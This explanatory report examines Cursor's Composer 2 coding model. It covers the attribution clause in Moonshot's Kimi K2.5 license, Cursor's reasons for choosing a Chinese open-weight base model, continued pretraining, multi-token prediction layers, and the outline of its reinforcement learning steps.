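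The license's revenue threshold is $20 million a month, or $240 million a year. According to figures collected by Silicon Canals, Cursor's annualized revenue was $100 million in January 2025 and $500 million by June, so it had passed the threshold before Kimi K2 existed. By early March 2026, Bloomberg was reporting more than $2 billion, or about $167 million a month. Annualized revenue is a projection from a recent period, but this figure would have to be more than eight times too high for Cursor to fall below the threshold. Cursor had far fewer than 100 million users, but meeting either condition is enough for the clause to apply.

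Cursor could argue that the relevant product was Composer 2, which had earned nothing on the day it came out. The argument is weak because Cursor sold the model only as part of its editor and related products. Even counted separately, Composer 2 would have reached the threshold once it brought in 12 percent of the company's revenue.

BestHub reports that the interface showed no attribution, and the way people learned about Kimi is better evidence of this. Fynn had to intercept a request to find the name, a customer asked about it in Cursor's forum, and Robinson avoided it in his first reply. None of this would have happened if the interface had prominently displayed "Kimi K2.5".

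It is less clear what Cursor should have displayed. In the mailing-list discussion, Richard Fontana (2025) of the software company Red Hat asked whether a company had to state that it had used Kimi K2 or brand its product with the name. A line such as "based on Kimi K2.5" beside the model's name in the menu would probably have been enough.

The clause applies only to the interface, so leaving Kimi out of the launch post, for which Aman Sanger apologized, was not in itself a breach. For the same reason, naming Kimi K2.5 in the technical report a week later did not satisfy the requirement.

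### The agreement through Fireworks

Robinson answered that Cursor was following the license through the terms of its inference partner, Fireworks. Moonshot supported his account, calling the arrangement an "authorized commercial partnership".

This arrangement is possible because a copyright owner can offer the same work to different people on different terms. Software companies often release a program under a public license and sell exemptions from its conditions. Moonshot could have allowed Fireworks to supply Kimi K2.5 without the display requirement, and Fireworks could have passed that permission on in its contract with Cursor. Cursor would then not have needed the public license.

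Fireworks could not have granted the exemption by itself. NVIDIA, which also hosts Kimi K2.5, puts the model under an NVIDIA license and lists Moonshot's Modified MIT License as additional information. A host can set terms for its own customers, but it can't release them from Moonshot's conditions unless Moonshot agrees. Robinson's answer therefore holds only if Moonshot had agreed to terms covering the display requirement.

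Fireworks' hosting of the model doesn't show that such an agreement existed. The blog Interconnected explained in July 2026 that hosting companies could download the earlier Kimi models and sell access to them without a deal with Moonshot. The public evidence for a deal is what the companies have said, and they have not disclosed who signed it, when, whether anyone paid, or what it required Cursor to display.

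If the agreement predated the launch and waived the display requirement, Cursor complied all along. If it only passed on the public terms, Cursor was authorized to use the model but still had to show the name. VentureBeat wrote that the use was "commercially licensed" and that Cursor might not at first have met the attribution requirements. Both statements can be true. The companies may also have made or extended the agreement after Fynn's post, in which case Cursor was in breach for about a day unless Moonshot forgave it retroactively.

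The Moonshot employees' deleted posts don't show when the agreement was made. Robinson's claim to be "following the license" suggests slightly more strongly that the license's terms were passed on than that they were waived, but a short post on X is poor evidence of what a contract contains.

### Would Moonshot have a claim?

Only Moonshot could bring a claim for breach, because it holds the rights, and it has publicly congratulated Cursor and called the use authorized. A court would probably treat that as consent, or at least refuse to let Moonshot go back on a statement that Cursor had relied on. Moonshot might still have a claim for the day before the statement, but it would gain little from pursuing it.

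Recording Law's *What Model Is Cursor's Composer 2.0?* lists the usual remedies in US copyright law. An owner can seek its actual losses and the infringer's profits, or instead statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, an amount Cursor was taking in every hour or less. A court could also order Cursor to stop using the model until it complied. That would be more serious, but Cursor could comply by adding a line of text. Recording Law doubts that Moonshot would enforce the license aggressively, because Moonshot may prefer to have a well-known company using its model.

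The wording of the license would also make it harder for Moonshot to claim copyright infringement. In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), a US appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of an open-source license can infringe copyright, even if the software is free. The decision depended on the terms being conditions of the permission, not separate promises. Moonshot put its added sentence after the warranty disclaimer, outside the conditions in the MIT text, so a defendant could argue that it is a promise. If that argument succeeded, Moonshot would have a claim for breach of contract instead and would have to show what the missing label had cost it.

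Whether copyright protects model weights is also unsettled. US copyright requires a human author, and a training algorithm sets the weights. A developer can argue that people chose the architecture, data and training method, but those choices may not amount to authorship of the weights. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, anyone who obtains them can use them without permission unless Moonshot can show that they accepted its terms as a contract. A signed agreement with Fireworks would then be more useful to Moonshot than the public license, because it would bind Fireworks even without copyright protection.

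### Meta's "Built with Llama" clause

Meta required a similar credit before Moonshot did. Its license for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, requires anyone who offers a product that uses the model to display "Built with Llama" prominently. This applies to companies of any size, but the credit can appear on a website, in a blog post, or in the product's interface or documentation. Anyone who trains a new model from Llama and makes it available must also start the new model's name with "Llama". Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out need a separate license from Meta.

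Under Llama's license terms, Cursor could have given credit with one sentence in its launch post, but it would have had to call the model something like Llama Composer 2. Moonshot's clause is stricter only about where the credit appears. It let Cursor keep its own name for the model, and it exempts smaller companies.

Some licenses require the credit in the model's files instead. One, reproduced in the software license database ScanCode LicenseDB, requires anyone who distributes copies of the model to keep an attribution notice in a text file with each copy. Customers who use the model through a server would not see that file.

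### Is Kimi K2.5 open source?

Robinson called Composer 2's starting point "an open-source base", but the display clause makes that label doubtful. The nonprofit Open Source Initiative maintains the most widely accepted definition of open source, a list of ten criteria. In July 2025, days after Kimi K2 came out, Stefano Maffulli (2025) asked members of one of the Open Source Initiative's mailing lists what they thought of the clause.

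Kevin Fleming (2025) replied that the clause violated the criterion against restricting fields of use, the one requiring technological neutrality, or both, because it assumes that every product has a user interface. A company that used Kimi in a service without one could not comply. Fleming thought limiting the clause to products with an interface would solve the problem.

Fontana also thought that the license probably didn't meet the definition, but was less sure whether Fleming's change would be enough. The revised clause would still single out large companies, and the definition forbids discrimination against persons or groups. But some differences in treatment are acceptable. For example, version 2 of the GPL, a long-established open-source license, gives noncommercial distributors an option that others don't have. Fontana also mentioned the troubled history of "badgeware", software whose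 license requires users to display the original developer's name.

These were informal opinions, since Maffulli had not asked for a formal review. "Open-weight" is the safer term because an engineer who hears that a model is open source under an MIT license could easily assume that a product built on it doesn't have to display anything.

### Stricter terms for Kimi K3

Moonshot changed its terms when it released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) noted that the company no longer called the license "modified MIT" and consistently described the model as open-weight, not open-source.

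The Kimi K3 License, which Moonshot AI published with the model, keeps the display requirement and both of its thresholds, but the name to display is now "Kimi K3". It adds a rule for businesses that sell access to models and give customers meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a business and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected called this threshold "comically low" and expected almost every cloud company that resells models to exceed it.

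A coding product like Cursor would not fall under the new rule on its own, because the license exempts products that confine the model to particular features or to a harness. But the rule also counts affiliates, and SpaceX, which has owned Cursor since August 2026, sells access to its Grok models. Cursor would now probably need an agreement with Moonshot to build on K3 from the public weights.

Cursor could avoid both the separate agreement and the display rule by using K3 through one of Moonshot's "certified inference partners", because the license exempts such use. This is very close to the arrangement Cursor claimed to have for K2.5, but the K2.5 clause contained no such exemption. The new text shows that Moonshot was willing in July to waive the credit for customers of approved hosts, which makes an earlier private waiver more believable but doesn't prove there was one. Fireworks has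 continued to work with Moonshot's models, and was offering K3 on Microsoft's Foundry platform within three days of the release, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

The new agreements should bring Moonshot some revenue, but they also give the US government more ways to intervene. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks courts might not let the government ban merely downloading open weights, because a download could count as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot is much easier to treat as a transaction that the Commerce Department can block or sanctions can prohibit. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited the new licenses as a sign that Chinese models that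 are cheap to adopt can become expensive once users depend on them.

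## Why did Cursor start from a Chinese open-weight model?

According to an appendix to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 because it did well on three internal tests and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. The test results alone don't explain the choice, since another Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.2, scored highest on two of the three. The choice of a Chinese model is easier to explain, because in early 2026 most of the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies, while the leading American companies kept their best models closed.

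### The three tests

Cursor compared several candidates before training and named three of them: Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, and GLM-5 from the Beijing company Z.ai.

FreshBench tests factual knowledge about programming. A question might concern the arguments of a function in a recent version of a library. Cursor's researchers searched earlier Composer sessions for moments when the model had to read a library's source code or search the web to solve a task. They turned these into question-and-answer pairs and had an agent with web access check the answers. This method makes the test hardest for models that share the knowledge gaps of the earlier Composers, whose base model Cursor never named.

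In the state-tracking test, the model is given a file and a long series of edits, and must reproduce the file as it stands after the last edit. An agent needs this skill late in a session, when the copy of a file it read early on is out of date. Cursor's test resembles LoCoDiff, a public benchmark, but uses Cursor's own code. Cursor also changed the scoring, because a single wrong character can make an otherwise correct answer count as a failure, and instead measured the average number of characters by which the model's answer differed from the real file.

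Negative log-likelihood measures how well a model predicts text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the test uses the probability of the token that actually comes next. For tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, the total is

−Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

With natural logarithms, a token to which the model assigned a 50 percent probability adds about 0.7 to the total, and one to which it assigned 1 percent adds about 4.6. Better predictions give a lower total. Cursor joined the files of its codebase in alphabetical order and computed the total over a rolling window, so each prediction used only a limited stretch of the preceding code. The codebase was private, so it should not have been in the candidates' training data.

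Cursor calls this test "codebase perplexity". Perplexity is usually e raised to the power of the average negative log-likelihood per token. The total negative log-likelihood is better for comparing models with different tokenizers, because a model with larger tokens makes fewer but harder predictions.

| Model | FreshBench (higher is better) | State tracking (lower is better) | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
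|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

Kimi K2.5 beat GLM-5 on all three tests, so DeepSeek V3.2 was its only rival on these results. Kimi led DeepSeek by 14 percentage points on FreshBench, but DeepSeek's error on state tracking was 23 percent smaller and its total on Cursor's code was 15 percent lower.

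Cursor also ran FreshBench and the state-tracking test on several closed models, and the results suggest that DeepSeek's lead in state tracking may not matter much. GPT-5.4 scored 103 on the state-tracking test, worse than all three candidates, but it was the best model on CursorBench, Cursor's private benchmark of real coding sessions. It also had the highest FreshBench score of any model, at 92.5 percent. DeepSeek's FreshBench score was closer to the 61.7 percent scored by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

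DeepSeek's advantage in predicting code is harder to dismiss, because Cursor argues that this measure predicts how well a model will do after RL. But Cursor's evidence comes from three versions of one small Qwen model, and the relationship may not hold between different models. Cursor also doesn't say which versions of the candidates it tested. Fine-tuning and RL tend to make a model worse at predicting raw text, so some of DeepSeek's advantage could come from differences in how much of that training each model had already received.

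Sanger gave a different account on X the day after the launch. He wrote that Cursor had compared many base models by perplexity and that Kimi K2.5 was the best. In the published table, however, DeepSeek is clearly the strongest on the only test of that kind. Sanger may have been thinking of other tests, but Cursor has not explained the discrepancy.

### Why Cursor left out agent benchmarks

Cursor would have chosen GLM-5 over Kimi K2.5 if it had gone by agent benchmarks. In Cursor's own runs, GLM-5 scored 42.7 on CursorBench against Kimi's 36.0, and 59.6 on Terminal-Bench against 47.3. It was also slightly ahead on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixes in several programming languages.

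Cursor deliberately ignored such scores. Its researchers argue that RL can change a model's abilities as an agent so drastically that its scores before RL are a poor guide to the final result. They consider knowledge and prediction better measures of what RL can build on.

Composer 2's results somewhat support this argument. The model scored 61.3 on CursorBench, 25 points above Kimi K2.5, while the gap between GLM-5 and Kimi was less than 7 points. But Cursor didn't give GLM-5 the same training, so nobody knows whether it would have scored higher than Composer 2.

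The same reasoning applies to Kimi K2.5's best-known fault, its verbosity. The review *Kimi K2.5*, written about two weeks after the model's release, called this the model's main problem. Kimi had produced 89 million output tokens in a standard set of tests, against a median of 14 million for comparable models. Selling the model unchanged would have been expensive for Cursor, but RL can teach a model to be brief, and Composer 2's runs were about as long as those of other models.

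### What else decided it

Besides Kimi K2.5's generally strong performance, Cursor mentions "its efficiency in our infrastructure". It gives no measurements of that efficiency and doesn't say how much each test counted. The designs of the three models suggest some possible reasons.

Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, compared with 37 billion for DeepSeek V3.2 and 40 billion for GLM-5. It therefore needs roughly 14 percent less computation per token than DeepSeek and 20 percent less than GLM-5. Kimi has many more parameters in total, but Moonshot trained it to work with most of its weights stored in four bits each, so it takes up less space than DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters at eight bits each.

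DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5 also use sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. This reduces the compute needed for long sessions but requires specialized training software. Kimi K2.5 uses a more conventional design, which may have suited the software Cursor already had.

Speed may have mattered too. Cursor's researchers write that they tested GLM-5 before starting to train. If so, the whole training process took about five weeks, because GLM-5 came out in mid-February. A model that Cursor's supplier, Fireworks AI, could already run would have been attractive on that schedule. Fireworks was one of eight providers offering Kimi K2.5 when the review appeared, and Sanger attributed part of Composer 2's success to Fireworks' inference and RL systems.

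### American and European alternatives

The three candidates Cursor named were all Chinese, though it may have tested Western models as well. The table compares the three with the main Western options.

| Model | Developer | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta, US | April 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion |
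| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral, France | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI, US | January 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia, US | March 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek, China | December 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI, China | January 2026 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai, China | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion |

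A base model with more parameters has room for more knowledge, and further training can't easily make up for a lack of capacity. VentureBeat points out how few parameters gpt-oss-120b activates for each token, less than a sixth as many as Kimi K2.5. This makes gpt-oss cheap to run, but it was seven months old by March 2026 and had never been the leading open-weight model. The testing company Artificial Analysis found it the most intelligent American open-weight model but placed it behind DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B (quoted in Willison, 2025).

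Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super was newer and better, but it arrived too late to be Composer 2's base. Artificial Analysis (2026) reviewed it on 11 March, eight days before Composer 2 came out. *Open-Source Speed Demon* (2026) reports that it scored 36 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten benchmarks, while gpt-oss-120b scored 33 and a Qwen3.5 model of about the same size scored 42. The same article reports that Nemotron beat Kimi K2.5 by 85.6 percent to 84.8 percent on PinchBench, a test of agent tasks. But by Cursor's reasoning, a result like that is a poor guide to which model will be better after RL.

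Arcee's Trinity Large came out at almost the same time as Kimi K2.5. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka (2026) judged that Trinity Large roughly matched GLM-4.5, an older Chinese model, while Kimi K2.5 set a new high for open-weight model performance.

The argument from size doesn't apply to Mistral Large 3, which was about as large as DeepSeek V3.2. But Mistral released it without a reasoning version, so Cursor would have had to do more training. Mistral also had a specialized coding model, Devstral 2, but its license excluded companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Moonshot's license only requires companies above that threshold to display the model's name.

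Chinese companies had commercial reasons to release their weights for free. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a feedback loop in which free weights and low prices bring wide adoption, which helps developers improve their models and attract more users. The number of Chinese companies releasing weights also grew quickly. Baidu, for example, went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026).

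### What the adoption figures show

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. The change is even clearer among derivatives, which are models made by training existing ones further. The Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026, while Europe's fell from a peak of 58 percent to 4 percent.

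Hugging Face puts the Chinese share of downloads over the past year lower, at 41 percent. Its figure covers all kinds of models on the site, including those by individuals, while Lambert and Brand counted only prominent language models.

These totals are weaker evidence about Cursor's decision than they seem. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for more than four-fifths of the Chinese downloads, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of all the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Automated tests download small models repeatedly, while a company that copies a large model to its own servers may be counted only once. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, described adoption of Kimi and the other newer Chinese families as "actually quite limited".

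In May 2026, eight of the ten most downloaded models with at least 250 billion parameters were Chinese, according to Lambert and Brand. The other two were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, which was nearly two years old. Kimi K2.5 was fifth, with 11.7 million downloads. Among models of 100 to 250 billion parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had by far the most downloads. American open-weight models were therefore popular, but developers who wanted a very large one had few recent American options.

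Chinese models have a smaller lead in quality than in downloads. On both public rankings that Lambert and Brand used, the best Chinese open-weight model passed the best American one in late 2024 and stayed ahead. They argue that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, because people tend to pick the best model available. Chinese models also lead in academic research, making up 60.5 percent of open-weight use among papers that used a single model family, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), while gpt-oss appeared in only 0.7 percent of the papers.

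The investor Tunguz emphasized the models' ages, saying the average American open model was eight months old and the average Chinese one was seven weeks old. These averages depend heavily on the choice of models. Nemotron 3 Super, for example, was days old when Composer 2 came out.

### The choice in December 2026

Western companies have since released much larger models. In mid-2026, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters (55 billion active), became the strongest American open-weight model. According to Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026), it scored 47.7 on the Intelligence Index, well above Nemotron 3 Super but below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 53.9. In late October, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, about as many as Kimi K2.5.

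Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. However, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

A company choosing purely on coding ability would therefore still have good reason to start from a Chinese model, but doing so now has more drawbacks. Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026), so it needs far more memory than K2.5, and its license is stricter. A company that wanted to avoid Chinese models could now start from a Western one of suitable size, which was barely possible in March.

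A new release isn't always worth switching to, either. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026) reports that Cursor kept Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2.5. This let Cursor build on the training it had already done.

In November, Cursor told two House committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Cursor now works with its owner, SpaceX, on the Grok models, so its next base model may well come from inside the company.

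## What did continued pretraining add?

Continued pretraining gave Kimi K2.5 more knowledge of code before reinforcement learning (RL) trained it on whole tasks. Cursor's measurements and a small experiment suggest that this made RL more effective. Nobody outside Cursor knows how much continued pretraining helped Composer 2, because the company hasn't published results for a version trained without it. Cursor also used this stage to train extra layers that let the finished model generate text faster.

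### Why train on more code first?

RL is a slow way to teach facts. A rollout ends in a score, which can show that an attempt failed but not that a library renamed a function. Next-token prediction corrects the model at every token, so the model can learn the new name from code that uses it.

Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, described a similar split between continued pretraining and RL on the Sequoia Capital podcast. In continued pretraining, which Cassano calls mid-training, the model learns about libraries, common code patterns and the world in general. The data included web text as well as code. Cursor tried to use mostly correct code, but a model at this stage can't tell correct code from incorrect and learns to imitate both. RL then pushes it toward code that works. Composer 1 had relied on RL alone.

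### Loss and perplexity

Training is meant to lower the model's cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-likelihood that Cursor used to compare base models, divided by the number of tokens. Suppose the training text contains the line "return total / count", which we'll treat as four tokens. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Actual next token | Probability before training | Loss | Probability after training | Loss |
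|---|---|---|---|---|
| return | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| total | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| / | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| count | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Average | | 1.15 | | 0.63 |

Perplexity therefore falls from about 3.2 (e to the power of 1.15) to 1.9. Before continued pretraining, the model was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens, and afterward as if it were choosing between two. Learning spelling and punctuation can lower a model's loss on a large body of code only so far. To lower it further, the model has to learn such things as which arguments a function takes.

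### The three phases

Cursor's researchers divided continued pretraining into three phases, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. They spent most of the computation on continuous stretches of text, called sequences, that were 32,000 tokens long. Shorter sequences need less computation per token because of attention, the part of the network in which each token draws on the ones before it. On average, a token has 16,000 tokens before it in a 32,000-token sequence and 128,000 in a 256,000-token sequence. Most source files also fit easily into 32,000 tokens, so the model can learn about a library without longer sequences.

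A shorter phase then extended the training sequences to 256,000 tokens. Kimi K2.5 could already handle text of about that length, so the purpose was probably to preserve that ability after so much training on shorter sequences, and to train it on code. Composer 2 needs this ability for sessions that fill its 200,000-token window.

Cursor finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on selected coding tasks. It doesn't explain why it kept the round short, but other research suggests a reason. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that repeating the fine-tuning examples raised a model's scores but worsened its loss on unseen examples, a sign of memorization. That loss helped predict how much the model would gain from RL. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), models from one family that scored better right after fine-tuning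 tended to do worse after RL. According to the paper, heavy fine-tuning makes a model's attempts too similar, which leaves few distinct ones for RL to reinforce.

During the run, Cursor measured the loss on its own codebase and found that it fell "log-linearly". In other words, each tenfold increase in training lowered the loss by about the same amount:

loss ≈ a − b log D,

where D is the amount of training so far and a and b are constants. This is steady progress, but at a rising price. If going from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens lowered the loss by 0.05, the next 0.05 would take another 900 billion.

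Lee Robinson said in a mid-2026 talk, written up in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), that Cursor keeps its codebase out of the training data. If that was also true in March, the model was getting better at predicting code it had never seen. But all of that code came from one company, and the improvement may have been smaller for other languages and kinds of software.

### What Cursor left out

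The technical report gives no token count for any phase. It calls the data "code-dominated" but doesn't name sources or give proportions. *Cursor Composer 2 report deep dive*, in the newsletter machinelearningatscale, notes that the report also omits total computation and training time.

Cassano's description of the run as "almost sort of pre-training scale" is the best public clue to its size. Taken literally, the phrase would mean trillions of tokens, as in Moonshot's pretraining of Kimi, but it is loose enough that the run could have been much smaller.

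On the podcast, the interviewer suggested that Cursor could train at this scale because so much code passes through its product, and Cassano answered "Yeah." This is weak evidence that Cursor trained on customers' code, because Cassano gave a one-word answer to a long question. Cursor didn't disclose Composer 2.5's additional pretraining data either, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Without knowing the sources, outsiders can't check whether the data contained solutions to public benchmark problems.

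### The Qwen experiment

Cursor tested the value of continued pretraining on a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. It is a mixture of experts with about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. Cursor applied its continued pretraining recipe in three amounts, called small, medium and large. Each amount was the same multiple of the one before, but Cursor doesn't give the multiple.

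They then fine-tuned each of the three models on a small dataset, put them through identical RL runs, and compared each model's loss after fine-tuning with its RL reward after a fixed number of steps. Models with lower loss earned higher rewards. The researchers concluded that cross-entropy loss "is indeed predictive of downstream RL performance". Rush made a stronger claim in Cursor's blog post, describing better base knowledge as "reliably translating into a better agent".

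Three data points are too few to justify the word "reliably". If the amount of continued pretraining had no effect on reward, the three rewards would still fall in the expected order one time in six. Cursor reports no repeated runs, so it's unclear how much the reward varies by chance.

The experiment also doesn't show what caused the improvement. The model with the lowest loss had also trained the most, so the effect of lower loss can't be separated from other effects of seeing more code. Cursor reported no run without continued pretraining. The researchers also compared rewards after a fixed number of steps, so the better models may only have learned faster, in which case the others could have caught up later.

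Even a lasting difference in reward might not carry over to a model 34 times as large. Kimi K2.5 started with more knowledge because it was bigger and had been trained on far more data than Cursor was likely to add, so it may have had less to gain.

### Evidence from other models

Other research supports Cursor's conclusion more strongly than its own three points do. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran the most thorough test, using chess because they could control all the data and check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and trained them with RL on puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, models with lower pretraining loss tended to solve more puzzles after RL. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 to 0.99, where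 1 would mean that ranking the models by loss exactly predicted their ranking on puzzles.

Shen and colleagues also found that models with more pretraining improved faster during RL. They saw the same patterns in 14 checkpoints of a language model trained mostly on mathematical text. However, that model had only a billion parameters, and the researchers trained their models from scratch, while Cursor continued pretraining a finished model.

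*OctoThinker* (2025) describes an experiment closer to Cursor's, in which RL started from three checkpoints of one model, taken after 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens of mathematical mid-training. The last two scored about the same before RL, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better afterward. This fits Cursor's reason for ignoring agent benchmarks when it chose a base model.

Cursor's experiment doesn't show whether using the same computation for more RL would have worked better. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) made that comparison in a controlled setting. With total computation held constant, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 percent on hard problems unlike those in the training data.

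For coding agents, the evidence is thinner. In *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved more real software bugs as mid-training increased from 50 billion to about 150 billion tokens, but this was measured before RL. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared two models during RL, one with mid-training and one without. The mid-trained model scored 63.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified at the start, against 61.2 for the other, and 63.0 against 60.4 after 20 steps. According to the paper, one short run can't show that mid-training increases what RL adds.

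Training reward, the measure Cursor used, may also be an unreliable guide to the benefit. In *MidTool* (2026), models with and without mid-training eventually earned similar rewards in RL, but the mid-trained models still did clearly better on separate tests of tool use. Cursor's comparison could therefore have understated the benefit as easily as overstated it.

Continued pretraining doesn't always help. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports that any amount of supervised mid-training made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model worse on mathematics and science tests. The effect evidently depends on the data and the base model, and Cursor has disclosed little about its data.

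Continued pretraining very probably helped Composer 2, but its share of the improvement is unknown. Composer 2's 25-point gain over Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench came from continued pretraining and RL together, and machinelearningatscale attributes much of it to realistic RL environments. To separate the two effects, Cursor would have to publish the result of the same RL run started directly from Kimi K2.5.

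### Writing several tokens at a time

The extra layers that Cursor trained during this stage make the model faster to serve. A language model normally produces one token per pass through the network. In each pass, the chip has to fetch billions of weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic, so much of its computing power sits idle. Speculative decoding uses that spare power to check several guesses at once. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) describes the version with multi-token prediction (MTP) layers, which works like this with three guesses:

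1. The MTP layers, which are small and cheap to run, guess the next three tokens.
2. The main model processes all three guesses in a single pass and computes its own probabilities at each position.
3. The software checks the guesses in order. At the first one it rejects, it discards the rest and picks a replacement using the main model's probabilities.
4. If it accepts all three, the same pass also supplies a fourth token. The cycle then starts again.

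The software accepts a guessed token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the probability the main model gives that token and q is the probability the MTP layers give it. Suppose the main model gives "total" 60 percent, "sum" 30 percent and "result" 10 percent, while the MTP layers give them 40, 50 and 10. The layers guess "sum" too often, so the software accepts that guess only three times in five, which lowers its share from 50 percent to 30. The software rejects a guess 20 percent of the time and always replaces it with "total", the only token to which the layers gave too low a probability. This raises the share of "total" from 40 percent to 60.

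*Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) notes that this procedure leaves the main model's output distribution unchanged, so the extra speed does not reduce quality.

In the example, the software accepts 80 percent of guesses. If each guess had that chance independently, three guesses would produce an average of

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ ≈ 2.95

tokens per pass. If guessing and checking made each pass 20 percent slower, the model would write about two and a half times as fast. With poor guesses it could even become slower, because the gain has to outweigh the cost of drafting, as *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) explains.

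### How Cursor trained the extra layers

The acceptance rate depends on how closely the MTP layers match the main model, so Cursor trained them to copy it, a method called self-distillation. Ordinary training on the line of code above would teach the layers only that the next token was "total". With self-distillation, they learn the main model's whole distribution, including the 30 percent for "sum". Cursor says it used this method because the layers learn faster.

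Cursor trained the layers from scratch on top of a checkpoint from the middle of the run, using the same data as the main model. It then trained them together with the main model during the long-sequence and fine-tuning phases, which helped keep them matched to the main model as it changed. RL changed the main model again, and Cursor doesn't explain how it kept the layers matched after that.

Multi-token prediction can also improve the main model, though Cursor mentions only faster serving. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) credits a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues with showing the improvement, especially for code, and DeepSeek-V3 with bringing the technique to very large models.

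It publishes no acceptance rate or speed gain. In tests on 7-billion-parameter models, *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports an average of up to 3.03 accepted tokens with DeepSeek's version of the method. Code should suit the technique, since closing brackets and repeated variable names are easy to predict.

The gain may be smaller in a busy commercial service. *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026) mentions doubts about real-world speedups when a server handles many users together, because the chip has less idle capacity for checking guesses. Checking several tokens at once can also require the chip to fetch several times as many experts' weights, because the mixture-of-experts design sends each token to its own eight experts.

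## How was the model trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks?

Cursor trained Composer 2 on groups of attempts at the same coding task, compared the attempts within each group, and made the better ones more likely. Self-summarization let a single attempt run far past the context window. Cursor has published most of the algorithm, a simplified version of GRPO. It has said much less about how it scored the attempts, and Federico Cassano declined to describe the reward signal when asked on the Sequoia Capital podcast.

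### One training step

A step goes roughly like this:

1. The training software selects coding tasks. It never trains on the same prompt twice. Later in the run it favors harder tasks, which Cursor identifies by the number of turns and thinking tokens in their rollouts.
2. The model makes several separate attempts at each task. The number per task is fixed, but Cursor hasn't published it. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks mentioned 16 and 128 as examples on the podcast, and said that one attempt might take 50 turns.
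3. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a reward. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the reward depends on whether the code is correct, how succinct it is, and whether it follows software engineering principles.
4. The software compares the rewards within each group of rollouts and updates all of the model's weights.

Dzhulgakov put the length of a step at 5 to 15 minutes.

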